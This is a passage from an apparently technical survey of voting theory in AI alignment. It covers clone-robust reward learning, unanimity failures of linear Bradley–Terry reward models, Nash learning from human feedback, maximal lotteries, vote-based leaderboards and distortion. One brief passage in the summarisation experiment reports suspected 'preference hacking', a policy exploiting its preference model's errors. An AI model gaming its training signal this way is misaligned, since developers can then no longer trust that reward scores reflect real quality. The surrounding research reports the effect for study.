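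Developers can change the voting rule by processing the annotators' choices before the fit. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems keep only the majority's choice on each pair. The fit then ranks responses by Copeland score, the number of other responses each one beats by a majority. A beats both B and B′, so it leads again. But a 51% majority now counts as much as a unanimous vote, and clones can still change the outcome. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each has one win. Adding a clone of C gives B a second win and leaves A with one.

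### Weights that discount clones

The number of clones in the data depends on how developers sample and filter a language model's responses. Exact copies are easy to merge before training, but near-copies are harder to deal with.

Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang defined robustness to approximate clones in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, which appeared at ICML 2025. A reward learning method has this property if, when developers add a response very close to an existing one, the two get nearly the same score and no existing score changes by much. The definition needs a measure of distance between responses, such as the distance between their embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent them.

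To satisfy it, they gave each response y a weight w(y), the probability that y is the nearest response in the data to a random point in the space of possible embeddings. Near-copies are close together, so they share the weight that a single response would have had. The new loss multiplies each comparison of y and y′ by w(y) · w(y′) and adds a penalty on large scores.

The weights work in the following invented case. Sixty of 100 annotators rank A above both B and C, the other forty rank A last, and 75 of the 100 prefer B to C. A leads B by 120 comparison wins to 115. Developers then add C′, a paraphrase of C that exactly half of the annotators prefer to C. Now B leads A by 190 wins to 180. If C and C′ each count as half a response, the totals return to 120 for A and 115 for B, and A leads again.

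The guarantee requires that annotators' preferences change only gradually as responses change, so they must split almost evenly between two near-copies. That condition fails if everyone notices a small flaw in one copy, as with B and B′. Giving A a weight of 1/2 and B and B′ 1/4 each, with a negligible penalty on large scores, only reduces B's lead over A from 0.31 to about 0.11.

The result also depends on the embedding. Halpern and colleagues observe that developers must now decide which responses count as close, instead of finding duplicates. An embedding might place "take this with food" next to "take this without food". The method would then treat the two as one answer, although the difference may matter a great deal to the user.

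### When everyone agrees and the model does not

So far, every response has had its own score, but a real reward model computes all scores from shared parameters. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern, Procaccia and four co-authors studied a simple version of this, which they call linear social choice. Each response has a list of known features x, and its reward is the weighted sum θ · x, with the same weights θ for every response. This corresponds to removing the last layer of a pretrained language model, freezing the rest, and training a new linear layer on top. Each annotator also ranks responses by a weighted sum of these features, but with their own weights.

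A linear reward can't produce every ranking. If three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can rank them only in ascending or descending order of that feature, which is two of the six possible rankings.

Ge and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry fit can violate unanimity when rewards are linear, though it never does when every response has its own score. This can happen even if every annotator supplies a complete ranking. The proof covers every non-decreasing convex loss that rewards a correct ranking at all, so switching to another standard loss doesn't help. All of these losses can also violate pairwise majority consistency.

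A small invented example shows how this can happen. Each response has a rating for detail and one for clarity. Two thirds of annotators care only about detail and one third only about clarity. They judge three pairs, each equally often:

| Pair | First response's lead in detail | First response's lead in clarity | Share preferring the first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | −20 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 60 | −20 | 2/3 |
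| 3 | 1 | 1 | all |

With only pairs 1 and 2 to fit, the loss is lowest when the first response's reward is higher by ln 2, about 0.69, in each pair, because the vote is the same in both. But the first response's lead in detail is three times as large in pair 2, so a weighted sum can give that result only if detail has a weight of 0 and clarity a weight of −0.035. The reward therefore gives no weight to detail, which most annotators want, and penalises clarity, which nobody dislikes. In pair 3, the response that everyone thinks is worse gets the higher reward.

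Adding the comparisons from pair 3 to the data doesn't correct this. The weights become about 0.008 for detail and −0.015 for clarity, so the worse response still scores higher. The two responses in pair 3 are so similar that changing the weights hardly affects the loss on that pair, but it greatly affects the loss on the other two pairs.

The original proof uses six responses. Two groups of annotators rank three of them in opposite orders, and each of the three has a near-copy. One copy is better than its original by both groups' standards, but their disagreements about very different responses determine the weights. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) identifies a wrong value in the proof, but the theorem still holds after correction.

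In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) reduced the construction to four responses and attributed the failure to a limit on the size of the weights. When annotators disagree, large weights increase the loss because they produce confident scores that are badly wrong for one side. Comparisons between very different responses and kinds of comparison that occur often in the data affect the loss most, so they largely determine how the weights are set within that limit.

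A large group of annotators will almost never be unanimous, so one could object that an axiom about unanimity rarely applies. Halpern and colleagues reply that unanimity is the strongest possible sign of consensus and that every standard voting rule respects it. Hollender and Kraiczy answer more practically by treating principles as the voters. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a written list of principles guides the comparisons. With only a few principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, one response can easily be better on all of them. If the reward model still ranks that response lower, training pushes the policy towards one that is worse by every principle.

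Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can also fail with a more flexible reward model, where the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree d. Their construction needs d(d + 1) + 2 responses, so 4 for a linear reward, 8 for a quadratic and 14 for a cubic. They proved a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer, and conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and transformers that work from frozen embeddings.

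However, the counterexamples in these proofs get larger as the model does. For a given set of responses, a sufficiently flexible reward model can give each its own score, and the Bradley–Terry fit then respects unanimity. Developers also often train the features along with the last layer. The theorems show that failures exist for models of a given size, but not how often they occur in practice.

### A voting rule for linear rewards

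Training on the majority's choices restores pairwise majority consistency in the linear model, but not unanimity. Ge and colleagues proved that every linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority must sometimes violate unanimity, because it treats a narrow majority the same as a unanimous one. If no linear reward agrees with every majority, the rule has to reverse at least one of them, and it may reverse a unanimous one.

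They therefore designed a rule that also uses the unanimous preferences, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It works as follows:

1. Count how many other responses each response beats by a majority.
2. Rule out all rankings that reverse a unanimous preference.
3. Put in first place the response with the most majority wins, among those that a linear reward can still rank first.
4. Fill the second place in the same way, given the first, and continue down the list.

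This rule satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. It also ranks a response first if a majority of annotators do, and the winning response stays first if an annotator moves it up in their ranking.

The rule solves a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, each time it checks whether a response can take a given place. With 1,000 responses, it may have to solve about 500,000 of these programs. The rule also relies on each annotator's own ranking being linear in the features. If some rankings are not, there may be no linear reward that respects every unanimous preference, and the rule may then return nothing.

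The rule has another drawback for training language models, because it determines the order of the responses but not how far apart their scores should be, and the policy depends heavily on those gaps. Ge and colleagues offer the model as a framework for comparing existing RLHF methods, not as an attempt to outperform them.

The rule also fails separability, which requires that if two groups of annotators each produce the same ranking, the combined group produces it too. An alternative, a version of the Kemeny rule, chooses the linear ranking that disagrees with annotators on the fewest pairs. It satisfies separability but not unanimity, and forcing it to respect unanimity makes it lose separability. Ge and colleagues leave open which axioms linear rules can satisfy together.

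### Changing the comparisons instead of the loss

Hollender and Kraiczy wanted a fix that keeps ordinary training, so they looked for one in the data. In the linear model, a comparison of two responses depends only on the difference between their feature vectors. The direction of this difference determines which response each annotator prefers. Its length affects the loss but not those preferences.

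Developers can remove the effect of length by dividing each difference by its length before the fit. In the example of detail and clarity, the weights become about 2.1 for detail and 1.8 for clarity, so the reward prefers the response that is better on both. In general, the directions of the differences also matter. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the fit respects unanimity if all differences have the same length, their directions are spread uniformly, and at least two annotators have different priorities. The guarantee covers every possible pair of responses, including pairs that nobody has compared.

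The proof uses the symmetry of the data. For weights θ of a given length, each annotator's contribution to the loss depends only on the angle between θ and that annotator's own weights, and a smaller angle means a lower loss. Suppose θ ranks some pair in the opposite order from every annotator. Then some rotation of θ reduces its angle to every annotator's weights at once. This lowers the total loss, so the original θ can't have been the best fit.

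Uniform directions without equal lengths are not enough, even with two features. Pairwise majority consistency can fail even when directions are uniform and lengths are equal, but Hollender and Kraiczy question whether the axiom is desirable here. If 51% of annotators share one set of weights and 49% share another, the axiom requires the reward to use only the larger group's weights. A small change in the groups' sizes would switch the reward to the other group's weights. Many developers would prefer a reward between the two.

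Real comparisons will not be uniform, since they come from whatever responses a model produces. Developers could give more weight to rare directions or collect extra comparisons there. No one yet knows how many comparisons would be enough, and this could be a serious obstacle when embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

### An algorithm tested on real rankings

The algorithm that Nasipuri and colleagues published in October 2026 takes the features and comparisons as they are. It adds a correction e(y) to each response's linear reward, giving a score of θ · x + e(y), which makes any ranking possible. The corrected scores must agree with every unanimous preference and, where possible, every majority preference. If the majority preferences form cycles, the algorithm first drops enough of them to break the cycles, while keeping every unanimous preference. It then looks for the weights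 that need the smallest total correction.

The corrected scores always satisfy both axioms. But the corrections exist only for responses in the data, so developers can use only the linear part to score new ones. The researchers therefore add a penalty for each preference that the linear part fails to satisfy, which makes violations less likely but doesn't rule them out. The calculation is one linear program, even if some annotators' rankings don't fit the linear model.

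They tested it on rankings collected for the Habermas machine. In each case, five people had ranked four statements written by a language model. The researchers sampled up to 500 questions at a time and represented each statement by a 768-number embedding, which they shortened in some tests. The table shows the percentage of majority preferences that the linear rewards reversed, first for all majorities (including unanimous ones) and then for unanimous preferences only:

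| Questions | Features | All, new algorithm | All, Bradley–Terry | Unanimous, new algorithm | Unanimous, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 27.95 | 31.30 | 13.69 | 14.93 |
| 100 | 100 | 14.51 | 23.37 | 5.91 | 5.70 |
| 500 | 150 | 23.48 | 25.71 | 9.26 | 8.34 |
| 500 | 500 | 13.31 | 20.50 | 5.07 | 3.34 |
| 500 | 768 | 1.39 | 17.51 | 0.44 | 2.24 |

With the full embedding, the new algorithm reversed 1.39% of all preferences, compared with 17.51% for Bradley–Terry. It also took about 12 minutes instead of 50. With shortened embeddings, the advantage was smaller, and Bradley–Terry reversed fewer unanimous preferences in five of the eight settings the researchers tried.

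Even the result for the full embedding is weaker than it looks. The researchers measured reversals on the same comparisons they had used to fit the rewards. Five hundred questions with four statements each give at most 3,000 pairs, so 768 adjustable weights allow a lot of flexibility in fitting them. The test doesn't show how either reward would rank new statements, even though ranking them is the reason for using a linear reward. The new algorithm also directly optimizes the quantity in the table, whereas Bradley–Terry is fitted to predict what share of people will prefer each statement.

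### Keeping more than one reward

A reward model with richer features can produce more rankings, but it must still give each response a single score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, divide a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. One arises when the features don't distinguish responses that annotators judge differently. The other arises when no set of scores can match the annotators' combined choices.

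In their example, two thirds of annotators prefer y₁ to y₂, two thirds prefer y₂ to y₃, and two thirds prefer y₃ to y₁. To match these shares, the model would have to score each response ln 2 higher than the next, so the three differences around the cycle would add up to about 2.08. But the differences around a cycle always add up to zero. The model does best by giving all three responses the same score and predicting an even split on every pair. It makes the same prediction if its features can't distinguish y₁ from y₃, so better features here turn one kind of error into the other without reducing the total.

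Dong and colleagues also report that, in experiments on several datasets, total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. With unlimited data, extra features shouldn't make the best fit worse, because the reward model can ignore them, so the result probably depends on how the researchers fitted the rewards.

Several reward functions together can represent such a cycle. Suppose a third of annotators rank the responses y₁, y₂, y₃, another third y₂, y₃, y₁, and the rest y₃, y₁, y₂. These rankings produce the majorities in the example, and three reward functions, one for each group, reproduce them exactly. In 2025, Halpern, Micha, Procaccia and Itai Shapira proposed learning a collection of reward functions from annotators' comparisons. Their criterion, pairwise calibration, is that the share of reward functions that score one response above another should match the share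 of annotators who prefer it.

Matching these shares doesn't always identify the groups. Suppose annotators split evenly between a blunt and a gentle answer to one prompt, and between a cautious and a permissive answer to another. The people who prefer the blunt answer might also prefer the permissive one, or they might prefer the cautious one. Two different collections of reward functions therefore fit the same shares, and if each annotator judges only one pair, we can't tell from the data which is right. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population, provided rewards are linear and some mild conditions hold. Asking people to pick the best of three responses can also reveal much more than asking them to compare two.

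Developers still have to decide how to use several rewards. They could train a separate policy for each, or combine the rewards with one of the rules Conitzer and colleagues discuss. *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) instead aims for a single policy that reflects groups in proportion to their size. With the three equal groups above, both such a policy and a maximal lottery would choose each group's favourite a third of the time. But if one group grew to 60% of the annotators, the maximal lottery would always choose that group's favourite, while a proportional policy would choose it 60% of the time.

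## Game theory teams in industry labs and Nash learning from human feedback

A reward model gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent a majority cycle. In December 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed training language models without a reward model. Their method, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), treats training as a game in which two policies compete to produce the response people prefer. Several of the researchers had worked on programs that play board games, and they reused the mathematics.

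### From board games to language models

DeepMind's game theorists spent years on games before they turned to alignment. In 2019, Marc Lanctot, Karl Tuyls and more than twenty colleagues released OpenSpiel, a software library for research on learning in games. In 2020, Lanctot and Ian Gemp worked with others to train agents to play Diplomacy without messages between players. In 2022, a large team that included Lanctot, Tuyls and Rémi Munos published a program that mastered Stratego, a two-player game in which each side hides the identity of its pieces.

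A good strategy for Stratego has to hold up against any opponent, and NLHF applies the same standard to a language model. Munos, Mark Rowland and Bilal Piot worked on both the Stratego paper and *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023), which has eighteen authors and appeared at ICML in 2024. Lanctot came to NLHF through voting theory, after working on ranking AI systems by vote with Luke Marris and with Kate Larson, who also holds a post at the University of Waterloo. He and Larson then helped show that NLHF is itself a voting rule.

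Meta also had a Diplomacy team, whose program CICERO (2022) combined a language model with strategic reasoning and reached human level in the full game, where seven players negotiate, form alliances and betray each other. Athul Paul Jacob and Gabriele Farina, who worked on CICERO, later studied how a language model could choose its answers by searching for an equilibrium. Noam Brown, who also worked on it, moved to OpenAI, where he has led work on multi-agent systems. All of these game projects were meant to produce strong players rather than to improve safety.

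Tuyls has since left DeepMind. By the time the NLHF paper appeared at ICML, two of its authors, Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and Matthieu Geist, had moved to the AI company Cohere. People have also moved into industry from academic social choice. Daniel Halpern, who worked on the voting axioms for reward models at Harvard, lists Google Research as his affiliation in the 2026 survey.

### A game between two policies

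NLHF replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt x and two responses, y and y′, and estimates P(y beats y′ | x), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y. Developers can prompt a language model to pick the better response, then train it further on human comparisons. Because the preference model compares pairs, it can represent a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

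A preference model should also depend less on which responses the data include. In the earlier example, adding a paraphrase lifted B's reward above A's but did not change the probability that people prefer A to B. Munos and colleagues therefore expect that developers could keep a preference model and update it with new data instead of retraining from scratch. With limited data, the model will still be less accurate on kinds of responses that are rare in that data.

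In the game, one player chooses a policy π and the other chooses a policy π′. The first player's payoff is the probability that a response from π beats a response from π′, averaged over prompts. The second player's payoff is one minus that. If both play an equilibrium policy, neither can gain by switching, so this policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy.

The policy with the highest average reward can lose most comparisons against another policy, even when the Bradley–Terry model describes people's preferences perfectly. In an example from the NLHF paper, three responses have rewards of 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and the policy must produce the first response twice as often as the second. The highest average reward, 0.73, comes from producing the first two responses with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Always producing the third response gives an average of 0.69 but wins 50.5%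 of comparisons against that policy. The constraint is artificial, but real training also restricts which policies a model can reach.

As in RLHF, developers want the policy to stay close to the starting model π₀, partly because the preference model is most reliable on responses like those it has seen. Each player therefore pays for its own drift:

payoff(π, π′) = P(π beats π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π₀).

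With any positive β, this game has exactly one equilibrium. (The paper writes τ for the penalty's weight and uses β for something else.)

The penalty limits a majority's influence on the trained policy. Suppose there are only two responses, A and B, and a share p of people prefer A. At equilibrium, the trained policy's odds of A over B are the starting model's odds multiplied by exp((p − 1/2)/β). Suppose p is 51% and β is 0.008, the value in DeepMind's experiment. If the starting model produces both responses equally often, the trained policy produces A 78% of the time. With no penalty, it would always produce A. But if the starting model produces B ten times as often as A, the trained policy produces A only 26% of the time, even though a majority prefers it.

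### How training finds the equilibrium

The obvious approach, training a policy against itself, can lead to cycles. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who keeps adapting to the current opponent moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Georgios Piliouras, who later joined DeepMind, and two co-authors described such cycles in 2018 for a broad family of learning methods. Training against the average of all past policies avoids the cycles but requires storing and running many copies of a large model.

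Munos and colleagues designed an algorithm called Nash-MD that needs only the current policy and the starting model. In its idealised form, it can set the probability of every response directly. With s for the step size, each round goes as follows:

1. Mix the current policy π with the starting model, giving each response a probability proportional to π(y)^(1 − sβ) · π₀(y)^(sβ).
2. Work out how often each response y would beat a response from this mixture.
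3. Multiply the mixture's probability for y by exp(s · P(y beats the mixture)), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.

They proved that the latest policy approaches the equilibrium of the penalised game. With suitable step sizes, its KL divergence from the equilibrium after T rounds is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). This bound is weak when the penalty β is small. For example, it is about 12.5 at β = 0.008 after 10,000 rounds. If the equilibrium almost always gave one particular response, a policy within that bound might still give it only about four times in a million.

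A language model has too many possible responses for this procedure, so the practical version works from samples:

1. Draw a prompt and generate a response y from the current policy.
2. Generate a rival response y′, token by token, from a mixture of the current policy and the starting model.
3. Ask the preference model for the probability that y beats y′.
4. Subtract 1/2 and the penalty β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). If the result is positive, adjust the model to make y more likely, and if it is negative, less likely.

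In this version, the mixing weight λ is a separate setting. At λ = 0 the policy trains against itself, and at λ = 1 it trains against the starting model. The convergence proof does not cover this version, which takes one small gradient step in each round, whereas the idealised algorithm solves the whole problem in each round.

With this procedure, NLHF requires more computation than RLHF. It generates two responses per step instead of one, and generating the rival response requires running both the current policy and the starting model for every token. The preference model also has to process both responses. This overhead is modest compared with storing a library of past policies, but generating text is a large part of the computation in this kind of training.

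### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a preference model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons. On test data, the preference model matched human judgments up to about 78% of the time and the reward model up to about 76%. They then trained a smaller language model for 10,000 steps with each method, starting from a version already trained on example summaries.

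PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger language model, acted as the judge in place of people. It compared 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of methods, so sampling error is at most about 2.3 percentage points either way. The table shows how often it preferred the NLHF model to the RLHF model:

| Mixing weight λ | Preferred to RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 (trains against itself) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
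| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (trains against the starting model) | 14.8% |

Mixing a little of the starting model into the training opponent helped, but mixing in a lot did serious harm. The model that always trained against the starting model beat it 94.3% of the time but lost badly to all the others. The researchers suspect "preference hacking", meaning that the model learned to exploit the preference model's errors against that one fixed opponent.

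The headline result of 59.8% is less impressive than it looks. It is the best of eight settings, and the results fall and rise again between settings 0.125 and 0.375 by more than sampling error would explain, so some of the advantage may be luck in a particular training run. The preference model used in training gave the same policy a much higher score against RLHF, 76.9% with the drift penalty included. The RLHF model was a strong rival, beating the starting model 99% of the time.

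Munos and colleagues presented the experiment as a demonstration that NLHF can run on a language model, and did not claim to have shown that it is better. They pointed out that the two methods rely on different learned models, whose quality affects the result, and that a fair test would have to be larger. The experiment also provides little evidence about disagreement over values, because a single judge decided which summaries were better.

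### Without the penalty, a maximal lottery

A maximal lottery, a concept from voting theory, is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average in majority comparisons. Germain Kreweras proposed it in 1965 and Peter Fishburn studied it in the 1980s. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues proved that NLHF without the penalty (β = 0) computes a maximal lottery, provided that people who are indifferent between two responses pick either with equal probability.

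The maximal lottery is the equilibrium of a game in which a response's payoff against another is its majority margin, the share of people who prefer it minus the share who prefer the other. If a response wins the comparison with probability P, its margin is 2P − 1. Doubling every payoff and subtracting 1 doesn't change which strategies are best, so the game with payoff P has the same equilibria. Hollender and Kraiczy note that machine learning researchers had reached the same solution in 2015 and called it the von Neumann winner.

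Suppose that 55% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 65% prefer C to A. The margins are 10, 20 and 30 percentage points. In a cycle of three, each response's probability in the maximal lottery is proportional to the margin between the other two. A therefore gets 20 parts, B 30 and C 10, or 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. To check this, consider an opponent who always answers A. It wins half of its comparisons when the lottery also gives A, 55% when the lottery gives B and 35% when it gives C:

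1/3 × 0.50 + 1/2 × 0.55 + 1/6 × 0.35 = 0.50.

Always answering B or always answering C also wins exactly half the time, so no opponent can do better.

Ordinary RLHF treats the same annotators differently. B and C have equal Borda scores, and A's is lower. If the starting model produces all three equally often and β is 0.1, the two methods give these policies:

| Method | A | B | C | Best win rate for an opponent |
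|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 6% | 47% | 47% | 54% |
| Maximal lottery | 33% | 50% | 17% | 50% |

In this example, the lottery's guarantee is worth about four percentage points against the worst opponent, who always answers B.

A response can also become less likely in the lottery when it gains support. If A's support against B rises from 55% to 60% and nothing else changes, the lottery becomes 2/7 for A, 3/7 for B and 2/7 for C. A's probability falls from 33% to 29%, while C's rises from 17% to 29%. The lottery must give C more weight as A gets stronger, because C beats A. This makes sense for a player who wants to be unbeatable, but it would be hard to explain to the annotators who had changed their minds in A's favour.

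Other properties are easier to defend. A Condorcet winner gets all the probability, and exact clones split the probability that a single response would have received. Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt proved in 2020 that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that satisfies suitable versions of Arrow's conditions. Halpern and colleagues add that NLHF has the best worst-case guarantee on average utility among methods that use only anonymous comparisons.

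Maura-Rivero and colleagues tried this on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They asked it for its favourite colour out of red, green and blue, and trained it on 2,048 simulated comparisons. In the first population, three out of five people ranked blue above red above green, and the other two ranked red above green above blue. Green plays the same role here as the paraphrase in the earlier example. RLHF produced red almost every time, while a training method from the NLHF family produced blue, the majority's first choice. When the researchers removed green, RLHF switched to blue and the other method still produced blue.

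They then gave each of three equal groups a different ranking, so that the majority preferences formed a symmetric cycle. The NLHF-style method produced each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF always produced green, although the rankings gave no reason to favour it. These runs confirm that training can reach the solution the theory predicts when there are three one-word answers and the simulated voters never make mistakes. Real responses are far more numerous, and the preference model would have to estimate most comparisons without direct data.

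### Should a model answer at random?

Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider a random choice more faithful to a divided population than an arbitrary fixed one. Language models already choose their words partly at random, so users are accustomed to some variation. They may even welcome it in a poem or a dinner suggestion.

Choosing answers at random is harder to accept where people rely on being treated alike. Two patients who ask the same question about a medicine could get different advice because of a random draw. NLHF cannot learn that people object to this, because annotators compare single responses and a policy's payoff is an average over those comparisons. An annotator who finds either of two answers acceptable, but thinks a model should not alternate between them, has no way to say so. A company could make the draw once and then always give the same answer, but if majority preferences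 form a cycle, a majority would prefer some other answer.

Randomising also has limited benefits for minorities. In another of the NLHF paper's examples, three groups of nearly equal size have preferences that form a cycle. The equilibrium gives each of three responses a probability close to one third, and these probabilities change only slightly when the groups' sizes change slightly. RLHF without a penalty would produce only one response and switch to another after a tiny change in the sizes. Munos and colleagues take this as evidence that NLHF reflects diversity better, but their argument depends on the cycle. When a majority agrees on its favourite response, NLHF without a penalty still gives that response all the probability.

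The published tests described here used a summariser and a small model that names colours, not an assistant with users. Halpern and colleagues use the phrase "deployed NLHF" to describe the use of a drift penalty in general, not a particular company's product. A developer that adopted the method would not get an exact maximal lottery, because the penalty pulls the policy towards the starting model and the preference model contains errors. How much of the theory would still hold depends on the strength of the penalty and the size of the errors, so a company that wanted credit for its voting rule would have to publish both.

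### Ranking AI systems by vote

The same researchers have also used voting rules to decide which AI system is best. The usual way to rank systems is Elo, a chess rating system based on the same formula as the Bradley–Terry model. Websites that rank chatbots by visitors' votes use closely related methods, so their rankings have the problems of a single score.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) shows how adding copies of one system can distort Elo's predictions about others. Suppose system A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. If ten copies of B enter the competition, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time, because most of the data now come from close contests with B, which pull the ratings of A and C together.

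They propose to treat each task as a voter that ranks the systems by how well they did on it. A voting rule then combines the rankings. Evaluators don't need to put scores from different tasks on a common scale, which is convenient when one task measures seconds and another counts correct answers. Of the nine rules they compared, only maximal lotteries had all three of the properties they considered most relevant:

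- A system that beats every other on a majority of tasks comes first.
- Adding near-copies of a system does not change the result for the others.
- If two separate sets of tasks each favour the same system, so does the combined set.

A lottery does not give a full ranking, so the method applies it repeatedly. It puts the systems with positive probability at the top, removes them, and computes a new lottery for the rest.

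The results of Nash averaging, an earlier method that Tuyls helped develop at DeepMind in 2018, show why they preferred voting to a more direct use of game theory. In this method, an imaginary opponent chooses the tasks to make the systems look as bad as possible. On results for eight learning agents in 54 Atari games, the opponent used only four games and left four agents tied for first place, while all nine voting rules put the same agent, Rainbow, first. On AgentBench, a test of 25 language models on eight tasks, the opponent put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping, the only task GPT-4 had not won. GPT-4 then tied with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, although every voting rule ranked GPT-4 first.

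These comparisons show that Nash averaging discards a lot of data, but not which voting rule is most accurate, because nobody knows the true ranking. In a third test, the researchers measured predictive accuracy by ranking players on most of 31,049 Diplomacy games between people, then checking how well each ranking matched the results of 3,000 others. Copeland, which counts majority wins, did best and was significantly better than Elo, while Borda was significantly worse.

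This test did not include maximal lotteries, the rule the paper recommends. With 52,958 players, the table of margins would have about 2.8 billion entries (the paper says million). The recommendation therefore rests on the rule's formal properties and on how sensible its rankings look. Evaluators also decide which tasks count as votes. If they include two versions of the same coding test, coding counts twice. Lanctot and colleagues regard this control as an advantage, since different users care about different tasks, but it also lets a company choose tasks that favor its product.

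### Rankings that hold up when the voters change

A maximal lottery can depend heavily on who votes. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, show this with two groups of users and three models. Among English speakers, model 1 beats models 2 and 3, and model 2 beats model 3. Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, which creates a cycle. Each of these majorities is 80%.

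If 51% of the voters are English speakers, model 1 is the Condorcet winner and gets all the probability. If their share falls by two percentage points, to 49%, model 1 and model 3 get about half each.

The researchers, a group at Harvard that includes Procaccia and Halpern and had some of its money from the Cooperative AI Foundation, therefore look for a lottery that does well whatever the mix of voters. They choose the probabilities to maximise the lowest margin against any rival model and any mix within some range. A number ρ sets the range as the share of the electorate that may shift from some groups to others. At ρ = 0 the result is the ordinary maximal lottery, and at ρ = 1 it protects every group separately. Working out the example gives:

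| Lottery | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest win rate in either group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal, 51% English speakers | 100% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Maximal, 49% English speakers | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% | 35% |
| Robust, ρ = 1 | 67% | 33% | 0% | 40% |

Model 2 loses to model 1 in both groups, but the robust lottery includes it because it beats model 3, which Spanish speakers prefer to model 1.

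Khalaf and colleagues applied the method to votes from LMArena, a public site where visitors compare the responses of two language models. They grouped the votes by the language of the prompt. The ordinary lottery put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one divided it among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On held-out votes, larger values of ρ raised the win rate in the worst-served groups and lowered it modestly in the best-served ones. The gap between results on the original votes and the held-out votes also shrank, from about 6% to about 2%.

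Such a lottery is easier to accept than random answers from a single model, since nobody has to draw from it. An organisation can treat it as a list of models worth offering, and can add conditions such as a limit on average cost. The method also resists companies' attempts to dominate a leaderboard by entering many weaker versions of a model, because those entries do not reduce any rival's share.

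Evaluators have to choose ρ, and they can base only part of that choice on statistics. With four groups and 10,000 votes, the paper's formula gives a ρ of about 0.05 to guard against sampling error in the groups' sizes at 95% confidence. Evaluators would choose a larger ρ if they expect the users to change or believe small groups deserve protection. They also have to choose the groups. LMArena's public data identify voters only by the language they write in, so a lottery that serves every language group could still fail older people or nurses in all of them.

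## Do the guarantees matter in practice? The dispute over distortion

The voting axioms and the guarantee behind NLHF concern which responses win comparisons. A company may care more about how useful its model is to people on average. Votes alone cannot settle that, because they do not record how much each person cares. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer response A to response B, and 40 prefer B. Both of these sets of utilities fit the votes:

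| | The 60 value A and B at | The 40 value A and B at | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0 and 1 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Case 2 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.24 |

A rule that uses only the 60–40 vote has to treat both cases alike. If it picks A, people in case 1 get 0.36 on average when they could have had 1.94 times as much. If it picks B, people in case 2 get 0.24 when they could have had 3.33 times as much. Picking A with 59% probability and B otherwise is safer, because the better option then gives only about 1.40 times the expected average in both cases.

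A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility the rule delivers from limited information. A perfect rule has a distortion of 1. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the measure in 2006, and the early results were discouraging. If people always vote for what they prefer, any rule that picks a single winner has a distortion that grows at least with the square of the number of alternatives, and the Borda count's distortion has no upper limit.

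### What noisy choices reveal

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, got much better results by assuming that people choose with some randomness. In their model, each annotator has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with the same parameter η for everyone. They use η = 4.6 as an example, at which a person picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 in 99% of comparisons.

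Someone who barely prefers A will then often choose B. In case 1, the 60 annotators who slightly prefer A pick it only 61% of the time, and A gets about 37% of all choices. In case 2, A gets about 75%. The two cases no longer look alike, and in each the response with the higher average utility wins.

Some information is still missing, because strong preferences count for less than they should. With a utility gap of 0.1, a person has a 61% chance of choosing the better response, which is 11 percentage points above half. With a gap of 1, ten times as large, the chance is 99%, or only 49 points above half.

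Gölz and colleagues use this flattening to construct a case in which every rule does badly. Suppose about 10.5% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and all others at 0.05. The special response is then worth 0.105 on average and the others 0.045. But at η = 4.6, every comparison splits evenly, so the special response can't be identified from the data. With many responses to choose from, a rule will almost always pick a different one and achieve less than half of the best possible average value.

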